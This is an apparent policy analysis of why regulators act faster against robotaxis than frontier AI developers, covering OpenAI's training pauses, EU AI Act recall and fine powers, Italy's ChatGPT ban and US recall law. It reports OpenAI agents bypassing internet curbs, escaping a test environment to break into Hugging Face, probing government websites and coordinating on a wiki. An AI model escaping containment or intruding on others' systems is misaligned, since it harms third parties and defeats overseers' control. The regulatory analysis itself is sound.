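The first entry comes from KQED. Reuters reported the August limits on Astra in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), and OpenAI described the training pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported the late September internet escape in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), and Reuters covered the cancelled release that same month in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the September pause to the discovery that agents had probed US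 government websites over the summer.

The investigations do not explain the timing of these pauses well. OpenAI's August pause came after the 15 states' letter, which is consistent with pressure from officials. But OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days after Alabama announced its subpoena, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, as California's investigation was becoming public. If it had paused mainly to satisfy investigators, it would probably have waited longer. The broadest pause also came within five days of a new escape.

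OpenAI's own alarm is therefore the most likely immediate cause. It called the July attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI was also under other pressures. After July it could no longer claim to be surprised by such an attack, and a second one would have given plaintiffs a much stronger case. In June the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which showed that it could take a product off the market within hours. OpenAI also had investors to reassure. None of these pressures depended on an order, and nobody outside the company can say how much each one mattered.

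The pauses were substantial and not merely public relations, because a developer that stops training its best models gives competitors time to catch up. But OpenAI chose what to stop and what counted as safe enough to restart. In September it said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Waymo had the same freedom after its pause in May, until the DMV took over the decision in November. No U.S. agency had equivalent power over OpenAI.

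### Could anyone have ordered the pauses?

California's Office of Emergency Services can receive reports under SB 53 but cannot restrict a model. Bonta could have asked a court in July for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days. He would have had to show an immediate danger with very little evidence, while OpenAI was cooperating publicly and saying it had the agents under control. He would have had a stronger argument by late September because the escapes had continued, but OpenAI had already stopped the work on its own.

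Criminal law was not much better suited to the problem. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would likely have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and could have led to an indictment or sanctions. That law generally requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the break-in. A prosecution would also punish the company for the intrusion but would not stop it from running further tests.

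The Commerce Department might have used export controls, as it did against Anthropic. It could perhaps have barred OpenAI's foreign employees from working with the unreleased model. That would have disrupted development, but American employees could have carried on with the same unsafe tests.

Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws, seem to have reached a similar conclusion. On 4 September, they asked the leading developers to negotiate a shared, independently verified limit on the pace of development, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported. They said this should not replace government action, but they asked for it because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

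## The European Union's power to restrict or recall a model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a frontier model, which no American AI law allows an agency to do. The Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

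Providers have had to follow these duties since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The later date matters little for frontier models, because developers replace them every few months.

### Serious incidents and their deadlines

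The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning highly capable models that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 55 of the Act requires these providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", but does not specify a number of days.

The deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

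| What the model led to | When the first report is due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadline for the first report runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved, even indirectly. That report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident.

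The Code gives developers five days to report serious break-ins by AI agents, even if nobody is hurt. Under California's SB 53, developers would usually not have to report a break-in that hurt nobody. The Code allows ten days to report a death. The deadline for break-ins is probably shorter because an intrusion, like a power failure, can spread while officials wait to hear about it.

### From questions to a recall

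The Commission will normally begin with a request for information. Article 91 of the Act lets it ask for the documents a provider must keep, or for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect an infringement first. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and the deadline, and include a warning about the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer.

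If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, for example after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

For these tests, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to ask for access to everything the provider's own employees can reach, including the weights and the computers that host the model. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did. California's attorney general, by contrast, was still objecting in November to redactions in the messages OpenAI had sent him.

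Under *Article 93*, the Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", request that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but the article does not set this condition for a recall.

Read literally, this makes the harshest measure the easiest to justify. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. The Commission's decision would be much easier to defend if it had evaluated the model first.

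The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting anything. If the provider offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic's talks with the US Commerce Department in June also ended in commitments, but the Commission would have to set out any commitments it made binding in a formal decision.

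"Request" is a soft word for a recall, though a provider that refuses one risks a fine.

Under the same procedural rules, which took effect on 10 August, the Commission can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if the provider appears on first examination to have broken the Act (a prima facie infringement).

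This power is the closest European equivalent to the California DMV's immediate orders. The DMV can act on a hazard alone, while the Commission needs both a danger and an apparent breach. A dangerous model would often meet both conditions, because providers have a duty to mitigate systemic risks.

However, the interim power may be open to challenge. It appears in procedural rules that the Commission adopted, but Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 do not mention it. A provider facing an interim ban could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that the EU's legislature had not granted.

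### A fine of €600 million

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of revenue for any company, whereas SB 53's maximum fine equals only minutes of revenue for the largest developers. Because the calculation uses the previous year's turnover, the fine is a smaller share of a fast-growing developer's current turnover. If turnover had doubled from €20 billion to €40 billion, for example, a €600 million fine would be 1.5% of the current figure.

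The Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, failed to answer a request or answered it misleadingly, refused access to a model, or ignored a measure such as a recall. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can also ask to see the evidence. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

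A large developer might still prefer the fine to a recall. Suppose European customers of the withdrawn model brought in a tenth of the €20 billion, or about €5.5 million a day. The company would lose €600 million, the amount of the fine, in about 110 days. If it expected a longer ban, it might be tempted to refuse the recall and pay the fine. The Commission could presumably fine it again for continuing to refuse. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate for them.

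### What the Commission has done

OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face attack before the new powers began. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed this on 23 July (Swissinfo, *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). OpenAI had publicly accepted responsibility two days earlier, so it probably met the Code's five-day deadline. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the attack reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

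The Commission sent its first requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since Mätzler's firm represents model providers and the 29th was a Saturday. One set of requests asked about security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

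The requests were probably legally binding, as Mondaq says, although according to Mätzler they were titled "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a simple request about some AI systems that the AI Office supervises. For general-purpose models, however, the provider "shall supply" the information under Article 91, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not.

In early September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about DseWiki, a German wiki for developers. Four security researchers had found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's used the site as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that the researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. Regnier would not say when OpenAI had sent the report.

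OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv treats this as a failure to follow the rules, but notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. A company can therefore leave a borderline incident unreported and argue about the threshold later.

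On 11 September Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A month later the press overstated what had happened by describing it as an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission had only asked for information and had not found an infringement, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

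The AI Office sent the two companies more specific questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She told ECO and three other outlets that requests for information always come first and that investigations were also possible (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

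The Commission does not appear to have restricted a model or fined a developer under these powers by the start of December 2026. In late November, civil-society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Some of this caution is reasonable. The powers were new, OpenAI had stopped much of the relevant work itself, and a court might overturn a recall based on weak evidence. But in November, 96 days after the powers began, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, which it could have asked in August.

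### Does the Act cover a test?

The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Hugging Face attack resulted from an internal test, and Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore doubt whether the Act applies to these incidents.

A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico gave a different view. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

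The official's reading has some support in the Act's preamble. *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, on ai-act-law.eu, refers to "the development or use of the model" in a passage on serious incidents. A recital can help a court interpret an unclear article, but it cannot override an exemption. OpenAI would also have trouble claiming the exemption for both models involved, because Swissinfo describes only one as a pre-release model.

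Even if the Commission's reading is right, it gives the Commission more power after agents escape a test environment than before. The Commission could question the developer after an escape, but it would have a weaker basis for inspecting the test environment beforehand.

### What a recall could achieve

The Act defines a recall of an AI system as getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The definition does not mention models, but a developer could easily disable the use of an online model by refusing requests from the EU. European businesses that had built products on the model would also lose access to it. Some people would get around the block by disguising their location.

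A recall might not affect the developer's own use of the model, because Article 93 concerns supply on the market. If the Commission had recalled OpenAI's public models in July, OpenAI would have lost sales but could have continued the kind of test that led to the attack. The Commission could request safer testing to reduce systemic risk, but only after an evaluation had raised serious concern.

Published weights are much harder to recall. The Commission's powers still apply to them, because the definition of "making available on the market" in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes supplying a model free of charge in the course of a commercial activity. The developer could take the files down, but it could not disable copies people had already downloaded and would often not know who had them.

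A carmaker can trace the owners of its cars, and nobody can duplicate a defective car, so the number of defective cars on the road falls as repairs proceed. But people can keep copying a model after a recall, and someone who wants to misuse it has no reason to delete their copy.

Recalling published weights would still have some effect. Large hosting sites would probably remove the files, and European companies would have good reason to stop selling products based on them. This would reduce careless use more than deliberate misuse. To prevent deliberate misuse, the Commission would have to act before publication, and its interim power is better suited to that than a recall. The Commission would also have to learn of the danger in time, and developers can publish without its approval.

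### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had ChatGPT taken offline in Italy three years before the Commission had any of these powers. On 20 March 2023, a software bug exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. Ten days later, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI promptly blocked users there.

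The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets national authorities limit or ban the processing of personal data. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so the order amounted to a ban on the service. Besides the bug, the Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, did not properly inform people about it, and did nothing to check users' ages.

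In April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, identify a lawful basis for training on it, let people object or have errors corrected, and ask users their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order. The California DMV has given robotaxi companies far less detail about what would satisfy it.

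The fine came much later, in December 2024, when the Garante announced a penalty of €15 million and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended it in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later. OpenAI had already changed its service in 2023 to get back into Italy, long before the Garante set the fine.

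Like the US Commerce Department with Anthropic, the Garante used a power created for another purpose. The GDPR suited a chatbot that had leaked its users' data, but it would poorly suit a model whose main danger was its ability to hack. The Garante's decision was also easier than a recall would be for the Commission, because it blocked the chatbot in only one country, over what it saw as breaches of familiar rules.

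A single national authority would now find it harder to issue such an order. In early 2023 OpenAI had no office in the EU that could count as its main establishment, so each country's regulator could act on its own. OpenAI has since based its European operations in Ireland, so the Irish regulator normally leads on its cross-border privacy cases. Other national authorities can still take urgent temporary measures on their own territory, but they must justify bypassing the usual procedure.

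## Does existing machinery explain why robotaxis are treated more strictly?

Authorities stopped robotaxis and frontier models at different speeds mostly because of the enforcement machinery they already had. That machinery explains less well why California's officials had permit powers over robotaxis but not frontier models, because politicians made both decisions. The six main cases vary widely in the harm they caused and in the powers officials had.

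| Case | Harm | Days to official action | Legal test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise crash, San Francisco, 2 October 2023 | Serious injury to a pedestrian | 22 | Cars unsafe for public operation, or misrepresented safety information | No driverless Cruise cars in California |
| Waymo and stopped school buses, autumn 2025 | No reported collisions | No stop order; federal investigation after 25 | A defect that poses an unreasonable risk | A recall, with the cars still driving |
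| Waymo in freeway closures, California, 5 November 2026 | None | 6 | Imminent hazard | No driverless Waymo cars on California freeways |
| ChatGPT data leak, Italy, 20 March 2023 | Exposed chat titles and payment details | 10 | Breach of EU privacy law | ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks |
| Fable 5 bypass, June 2026 | No reported attack | 1 | Unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, and essential technology | Two models offline worldwide |
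| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, 11 July 2026 | A break-in, with nobody injured | No stop order; first subpoena after 44, California's lawsuit after 128 | Unfair competition and public nuisance, which the state must prove in court | Nothing binding by early December |

The count for Fable 5 starts when Amazon warned officials. The count for the school buses starts with the first incident that Waymo traced to its software. The count for the freeway ban would be 177 days if it started from the "similar incidents" of 18 May that a DMV spokesperson mentioned in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

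The amount of harm does not predict the speed of the response. The only serious injury led to the slowest of the four stop orders, while the fastest followed the discovery of a weakness with no publicly reported use in an attack. In all four cases, officials could act without first persuading a judge. The Austin school district and California's attorney general did not have that power.

This pattern is partly true by definition, because an authority cannot issue an order it has no power to issue. Cases where an authority had a suitable power and chose not to use it are more informative.

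### Why counting stop orders is not enough

Suppose *c* is the chance that an authority has a usable power when something goes wrong, and *t* is the chance that it uses that power if it has one. The chance of a stop order is then *c* × *t*.

Some invented values show the difficulty. If *c* is 0.9 and *t* is 0.3 for robotaxis, their product is 0.27. If *c* is 0.1 and *t* is 0.9 for frontier models, their product is 0.09. In a hundred incidents of each kind, authorities would stop a robotaxi operator 27 times and a model developer nine times.

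Given a usable power, these authorities would be only a third as willing to act against a robotaxi as against a model, although counting only their orders would make them look three times as strict with robotaxis. If legislators gave them equally good powers over models, raising *c* to 0.9, the figure for models would rise to 0.81, three times that for robotaxis.

Counting orders gives only the product of the two numbers, so a *c* of 0.3 and a *t* of 0.9 would also give 0.27. Cases where the authority clearly had the power, or where its powers changed and little else did, help separate the two. The California DMV comes closest to the second kind, since it had to negotiate with Cruise for a smaller fleet in 2023 but could order Waymo off freeways in 2026.

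Even *t* is an imperfect measure of risk tolerance. Officials may leave a power unused because the harm was small, the evidence was weak or they expected to lose in court. They may also use a power against a company they dislike, over a risk they would otherwise have accepted.

### Powers that officials left unused

The California DMV could have barred Waymo from freeways after seven of its cars drove into a closure on 18 May 2026, but it appears to have left the matter to the company. State officials had been accommodating before that. The DMV allowed Waymo to operate across the entire Bay Area and nearly all of Southern California in November 2025 (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025), five weeks after NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation. The California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan on 14 August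 2026, two months after the construction-zone recall.

California's *t* for robotaxis therefore seems modest. The DMV had acted against only two companies by June 2026, although by the California State Assembly's count, Waymo alone had driven 61.5 million miles since 2023.

Regulators have used existing powers over AI models in some cases but not in others. Italy's data protection authority and the US Commerce Department each found an existing power that applied to a model and used it quickly. The European Commission has been able to restrict models since August 2026 but has so far only asked questions about OpenAI's incidents. The Commerce Department did not use export controls against OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, although those controls would have been poorly suited to that case.

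These cases are too few to estimate *t* for models, and they are well known partly because something dramatic happened. But they show that authorities with the means to stop a model are sometimes strict. The Commerce Department's order is particularly good evidence for the machinery explanation, because American officials acted at least as abruptly against Anthropic as the DMV ever had against a robotaxi company.

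### A recall power from 1966

In 1966, 43 years before Google began its self-driving project, Congress created the federal power behind Waymo's recalls. Mashaw and Harfst write in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that Congress mainly wanted a new agency to write standards that would force carmakers to develop safer technology, and that it added the recall power "almost as an afterthought".

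Court rulings then made it harder for the agency to set standards than to order recalls. Between 1968 and 1978 the agency lost six of the ten cases in which judges reviewed its rules. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practical, which the agency could hardly supply for technology that carmakers had not yet installed. In recall cases, however, judges accepted that a safety-related part was defective if more than a trivial number had failed. The agency did not have to explain why the parts failed or show that anyone had been injured.

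This makes Waymo's recalls over faults that caused no collisions look less unusual. This rule comes from cases the government won in the 1970s over ordinary parts such as wheels and windscreen wipers.

Public opinion had the same effect. In the 1974 model year, carmakers sold cars that would not start until people fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated the device, and Congress banned it, although safety campaigners estimated that it might save ten thousand lives a year. The same law required carmakers to repair defects for free and let the agency issue subpoenas and inspect factories. People accepted a heavy burden on carmakers but rejected a small one on themselves, for reasons that had little to do with the size of the risk.

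Mashaw and Harfst argued in an earlier book, *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, that this legal environment, not pressure from carmakers, caused the shift from rules to recalls. The legal scholar Coglianese disputed their account before a Senate subcommittee in 2013. He said that NHTSA had continued to issue many rules, and that recalls had not increased after the agency lost court cases over rules or won cases over recalls.

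Mashaw and Harfst replied that many of the later rules had little effect, and that the average number of vehicles recalled each year had risen by 132 percent between 1966–1985 and 1986–2015. Vehicle registrations rose by about 64 percent. These figures don't show that court decisions caused the growth in recalls. On either account, NHTSA had decades of practice with recalls before there were driverless cars to recall, which matters more for robotaxis than why recalls grew.

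Driverless cars also extended the reach of the recall power without a new statute. NHTSA attributes 94 percent of crashes to drivers' decisions or errors, which a recall cannot correct. If a computer makes the same error, that error may be a product defect. Mashaw and Harfst therefore expected more crashes to become grounds for a federal investigation.

A standard written specifically for driverless cars would probably have taken much longer. NHTSA began considering safety standards for electric vehicles in 1991 and issued one in 2010, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation*.

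Frequent recalls do not show that officials consider the danger unusually high. McDonald (2009), in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public*, wrote that nobody really knew whether the safety benefits of recalls justified their costs. Mashaw and Harfst had similar doubts about recalling ordinary cars, because defects cause few crashes, but thought recalls were more promising for self-driving cars.

Frontier model developers are not subject to a comparable body of law. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI have nonetheless compared building AI safeguards to improving roads and enforcing seat-belt and traffic laws, the Los Angeles Times reported. They wrote that the goal "wasn't to stop people from driving". The history of cars supports more compulsion than this comparison suggests. Seat-belt use among Americans rose from about 14 percent in 1983 to nearly 80 percent two decades later, after many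 states had made seat belts compulsory. Carmakers also faced recalls throughout that time.

### Laws written for driverless cars

California's permit powers are harder to explain by existing machinery, because legislators wrote them for automated cars. Senate Bill 1298, which became law in 2012, required the DMV to write rules for testing and operating the cars. Before then, California had neither prohibited nor specifically regulated them, and it could have continued to leave them alone. Under the DMV's current rules, nobody may deploy an automated car on a public road until the department has approved an application.

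The legislature had therefore judged the risk before any robotaxi carried a paying passenger. It also wanted to encourage testing, and Google supported a law that would give its cars a clear legal status. But legislators would have had little reason to require approval if they had thought the danger trivial. The DMV's high *c* in 2026 partly reflects legislators' concerns in 2012.

Britain made a more explicit judgment in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act requires ministers to set safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than the average driver's, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The Act also creates powers to authorise vehicles, license operators, suspend authorisations, penalise companies and investigate incidents. Parliament created these powers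 before Britain had a commercial robotaxi service. It passed no comparable law for frontier models that year.

Some safety experts also want robotaxis to meet a higher standard than human drivers. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told CBS News that self-driving vehicles "need to be held to a higher standard". Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said she believed society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were transparent about safety (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). California's treatment of Cruise suggests she is right that transparency matters, but it does not show whether people would accept a death.

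In California and New York, by contrast, the legislatures approved stronger powers over models, but the governors rejected them or bargained them away. According to Rozenshtein, the Biden administration put model weights on the export-control list, but President Trump rescinded the rule after returning to office. The Trump administration then had to improvise an order against Anthropic in 2026.

These decisions are evidence against the idea that authorities merely happened to have better machinery for cars. However, someone can fear a technology and still doubt that a particular law will help.

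Existing institutions also made it easier to choose stricter rules for robotaxis. California could assign the new permit program to a department that already licensed drivers and registered vehicles, whereas the Frontier Model Division in the early version of SB 1047 would have started with no staff. Legislators may be more willing to write a new law if an agency is ready to administer it.

### Gatekeepers for new risks

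Another explanation for the robotaxi permits comes from Huber (1983), who argued in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* that American law treats new risks more harshly than familiar ones. Companies can carry on with a familiar risk until an agency has evidence of a hazard and sets a standard, but if the risk is new, they must first convince a gatekeeper that their product is acceptably safe.

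Under the second system, uncertainty counts against the company. Huber pointed out that a gatekeeper can refuse a product because it does not know enough, while an agency that sets standards needs evidence of danger. The DMV reasoned like a gatekeeper when it stopped Cruise's driverless test cars in 2023, since it had not yet determined whether those cars shared the fault.

Huber thought the difference came mainly from politics. Strict rules for an established product cost companies money and may take away something people already use. Keeping out a new product seems painless because the consumers who would have benefited don't know what they are missing. He considered keeping new products out a serious mistake, since they often replace something more dangerous.

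Huber's account fits California's robotaxis fairly well. Nobody depended on them in 2012, so the state could require permits without taking a service away from anyone. Human drivers kill and injure people every day, but a legislature that made them prove they were safe as thoroughly as Waymo must would face fierce public opposition. Huber would probably ask the DMV to compare robotaxis with the human-driven cars they replace, which the department did not do in its orders against Cruise.

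Federal law treats robotaxis as a familiar product, while California treats them as something new that needs permission. Huber gave the example of American regulators, who set standards for cars but screen aircraft before they fly. A robotaxi is legally a car, so it falls under the more lenient federal system.

Frontier models do not fit Huber's pattern. They are new, and experts disagree about how dangerous they are, but American developers do not need a gatekeeper's approval. Timing may be the main reason. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and California's legislature did not vote on SB 1047 until 2024. By then many people and businesses were using these models, and investors had put large sums into them. A strict law could have taken away something they already valued, so frontier models already had the political advantages of an old technology.

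Models are also hard to screen because they have many uses. A drug company asks for approval of a drug to treat a particular illness, so an agency can weigh the benefits for those patients against the side effects. A frontier model may help one person write a letter and another look for flaws in a power company's software. An agency would have to decide which uses to test and how much misuse to accept.

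Huber's theory is better read as a tendency than a rule. Texas also had no established robotaxi business in 2017, but its legislature chose not to require state authorisation. Legislators who see a new technology as an economic opportunity may prefer to attract it with light regulation.

### Harm that people can see

Regulators might treat robotaxis more strictly because the cars' mistakes are easier to see. When a car drives into a construction zone, workers and other drivers are there to see it, and people may film it. It is also clear who should fix the problem. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said that "the manufacturer is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior", according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. When someone follows a chatbot's advice and hurts another person, the developer can argue that the user was to blame.

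This explanation fits the two most important model cases poorly. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack eight days after it ended, but no American authority ordered the company to stop. Anthropic's bypass had no known victim, but the Commerce Department acted within a day.

Visible harm may matter more when legislators decide which powers to create. They can easily imagine a driverless car hitting a child, and every constituent uses the roads. It takes more explanation to show someone who has never heard of Hugging Face why an escaped AI agent should worry them. If so, visibility affects *c* more than it affects how quickly officials use a power they already have.

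### Public roads

States control public roads, so it seems natural for them to decide who may drive there. A model developer runs its software on private computers and doesn't need similar permission from the state.

Existing machinery explains some of the difference, but the comparison is flawed because the DMV's permits cover only public roads. Cruise could continue its closed-course and simulation work in 2023 after it had stopped driving on streets. OpenAI's test in July was more like closed-course work than a commercial robotaxi ride, so it would be fairer to compare the DMV's permits with rules for releasing models to the public. But OpenAI's agents left their test environment and entered someone else's systems, and a test car does not normally leave a closed course.

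Control of the roads is neither necessary nor sufficient for a licensing system. As Huber noted, the federal government screens drugs, pesticides and nuclear power plants, which are mostly made or run on private property. Texas controlled its roads for years without requiring an authorisation for driverless cars. Controlling the roads makes it easier for a state to require permits, but legislators still have to decide to do so.

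### Repairs that officials can check

An official may be more willing to stop a company from operating if it has a clear way to resume. The DMV can name the situations that a robotaxi must handle. It is less clear how OpenAI could prove that its agents will never escape again. A hundred successful tests would be encouraging, but a more capable model might find a way out that nobody had tried.

In practice, officials have not found robotaxi repairs easy to check either. Waymo resumed freeway driving in the summer of 2026 after updating its software, but Engadget observed that the changes apparently did not fully solve the problem. Its school-bus fix had similar problems. In both cases, the evidence that the repair fell short came from new incidents, not from an official test beforehand.

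Some of the repairs in the model cases were also specific. Anthropic built a classifier and reported how often it blocked the bypass, although the company did the measuring itself. Italy's authority gave OpenAI a list of conditions that the company could largely meet within weeks. Whether officials can check a repair depends on the fault as well as the industry. A fix for a narrow bypass may be easier to test than a car's behaviour in every possible construction zone.

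Regulators can more easily correct a mistaken decision to let a robotaxi company return, because a police officer, passenger or construction worker may notice if a repair fails on the road. When a repair to an AI test environment fails, the developer may be the only one who can tell.

### Money and jobs

A governor might well hesitate to give an agency the power to shut down frontier AI companies, because the industry brings California a great deal of money. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital related to the industry in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to budget projections, the money helped turn a state deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus.

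That motive is plausible but difficult to prove. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, before the 2026 investment, so only the hope of such investment could have influenced him. California also sued OpenAI even as the state benefited from the boom. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, so the AI companies have not opposed every new law.

Company wealth does not explain the difference between the two industries very well. Alphabet owns Waymo and develops frontier models through Google. Amazon owns the robotaxi company Zoox and invests in Anthropic. If wealth were enough to secure lenient treatment, Waymo should have received it too.

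Robotaxis have better-organised opponents than frontier AI does. Axios reports that unions worried about drivers' jobs have helped defeat legislation in many states. Uber, which wants to keep Waymo from getting too far ahead, is lobbying for laws that would require robotaxis and human drivers to share a network. In August the Teamsters (2026) announced a lawsuit to overturn California's rules for driverless trucks, citing Waymo's safety record and warning that trucks weigh up to 16 times as much. AI may also threaten many people's jobs, but they work in different occupations and seldom belong to one union.

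Some of the pressure on robotaxis has little to do with safety. A bill in Washington, D.C., would cap the number of robotaxis and tax them 15 cents a mile to discourage empty cars from circling. This makes it harder to infer risk tolerance from strict rules, because a city can restrict robotaxis to reduce traffic or protect jobs even if it thinks they are safe.

Union influence doesn't always strengthen enforcement. When unions defeat a bill that would have allowed robotaxis, the state may also go without the permit system and suspension powers in that bill. Minneapolis, Portland and New Orleans have been trying to write local rules for test cars that are already on their streets.

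### Are robotaxis really treated more strictly?

Robotaxis do not face strict controls everywhere in the United States. Until 28 May 2026, a company could run them commercially in Texas without state authorisation. They do not need federal approval before carrying passengers, and Congress has not passed a law specifically for automated vehicles.

Mashaw and Harfst recount that at a 2016 hearing, a Google representative suggested giving NHTSA the power to approve new safety technology, so that companies would not have to wait for a new regulation. Congress has not created such a system. The Los Angeles Times reported that NHTSA opened an investigation one day after Tesla launched its Cybercab service in Austin, when the cars were already on the road.

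Federal policy is also becoming more permissive in some respects. Axios reports that the Trump administration is rewriting safety standards to make it easier for companies to build cars without steering wheels or pedals. At the same time, NHTSA is trying to stop robotaxis from interfering with emergency crews.

The claim that robotaxis face stricter treatment is strongest in California, where the state can act against robotaxi operators through their permits but must go to court to act against frontier AI developers.

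The harshest federal measure of 2026 was a Commerce Department order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide within hours. NHTSA took no Waymo cars off the road over problems around school buses or in construction zones. But one improvised order is not enough to show that federal officials are generally stricter with AI developers, especially since no order appears to have followed the Hugging Face attack a month later.
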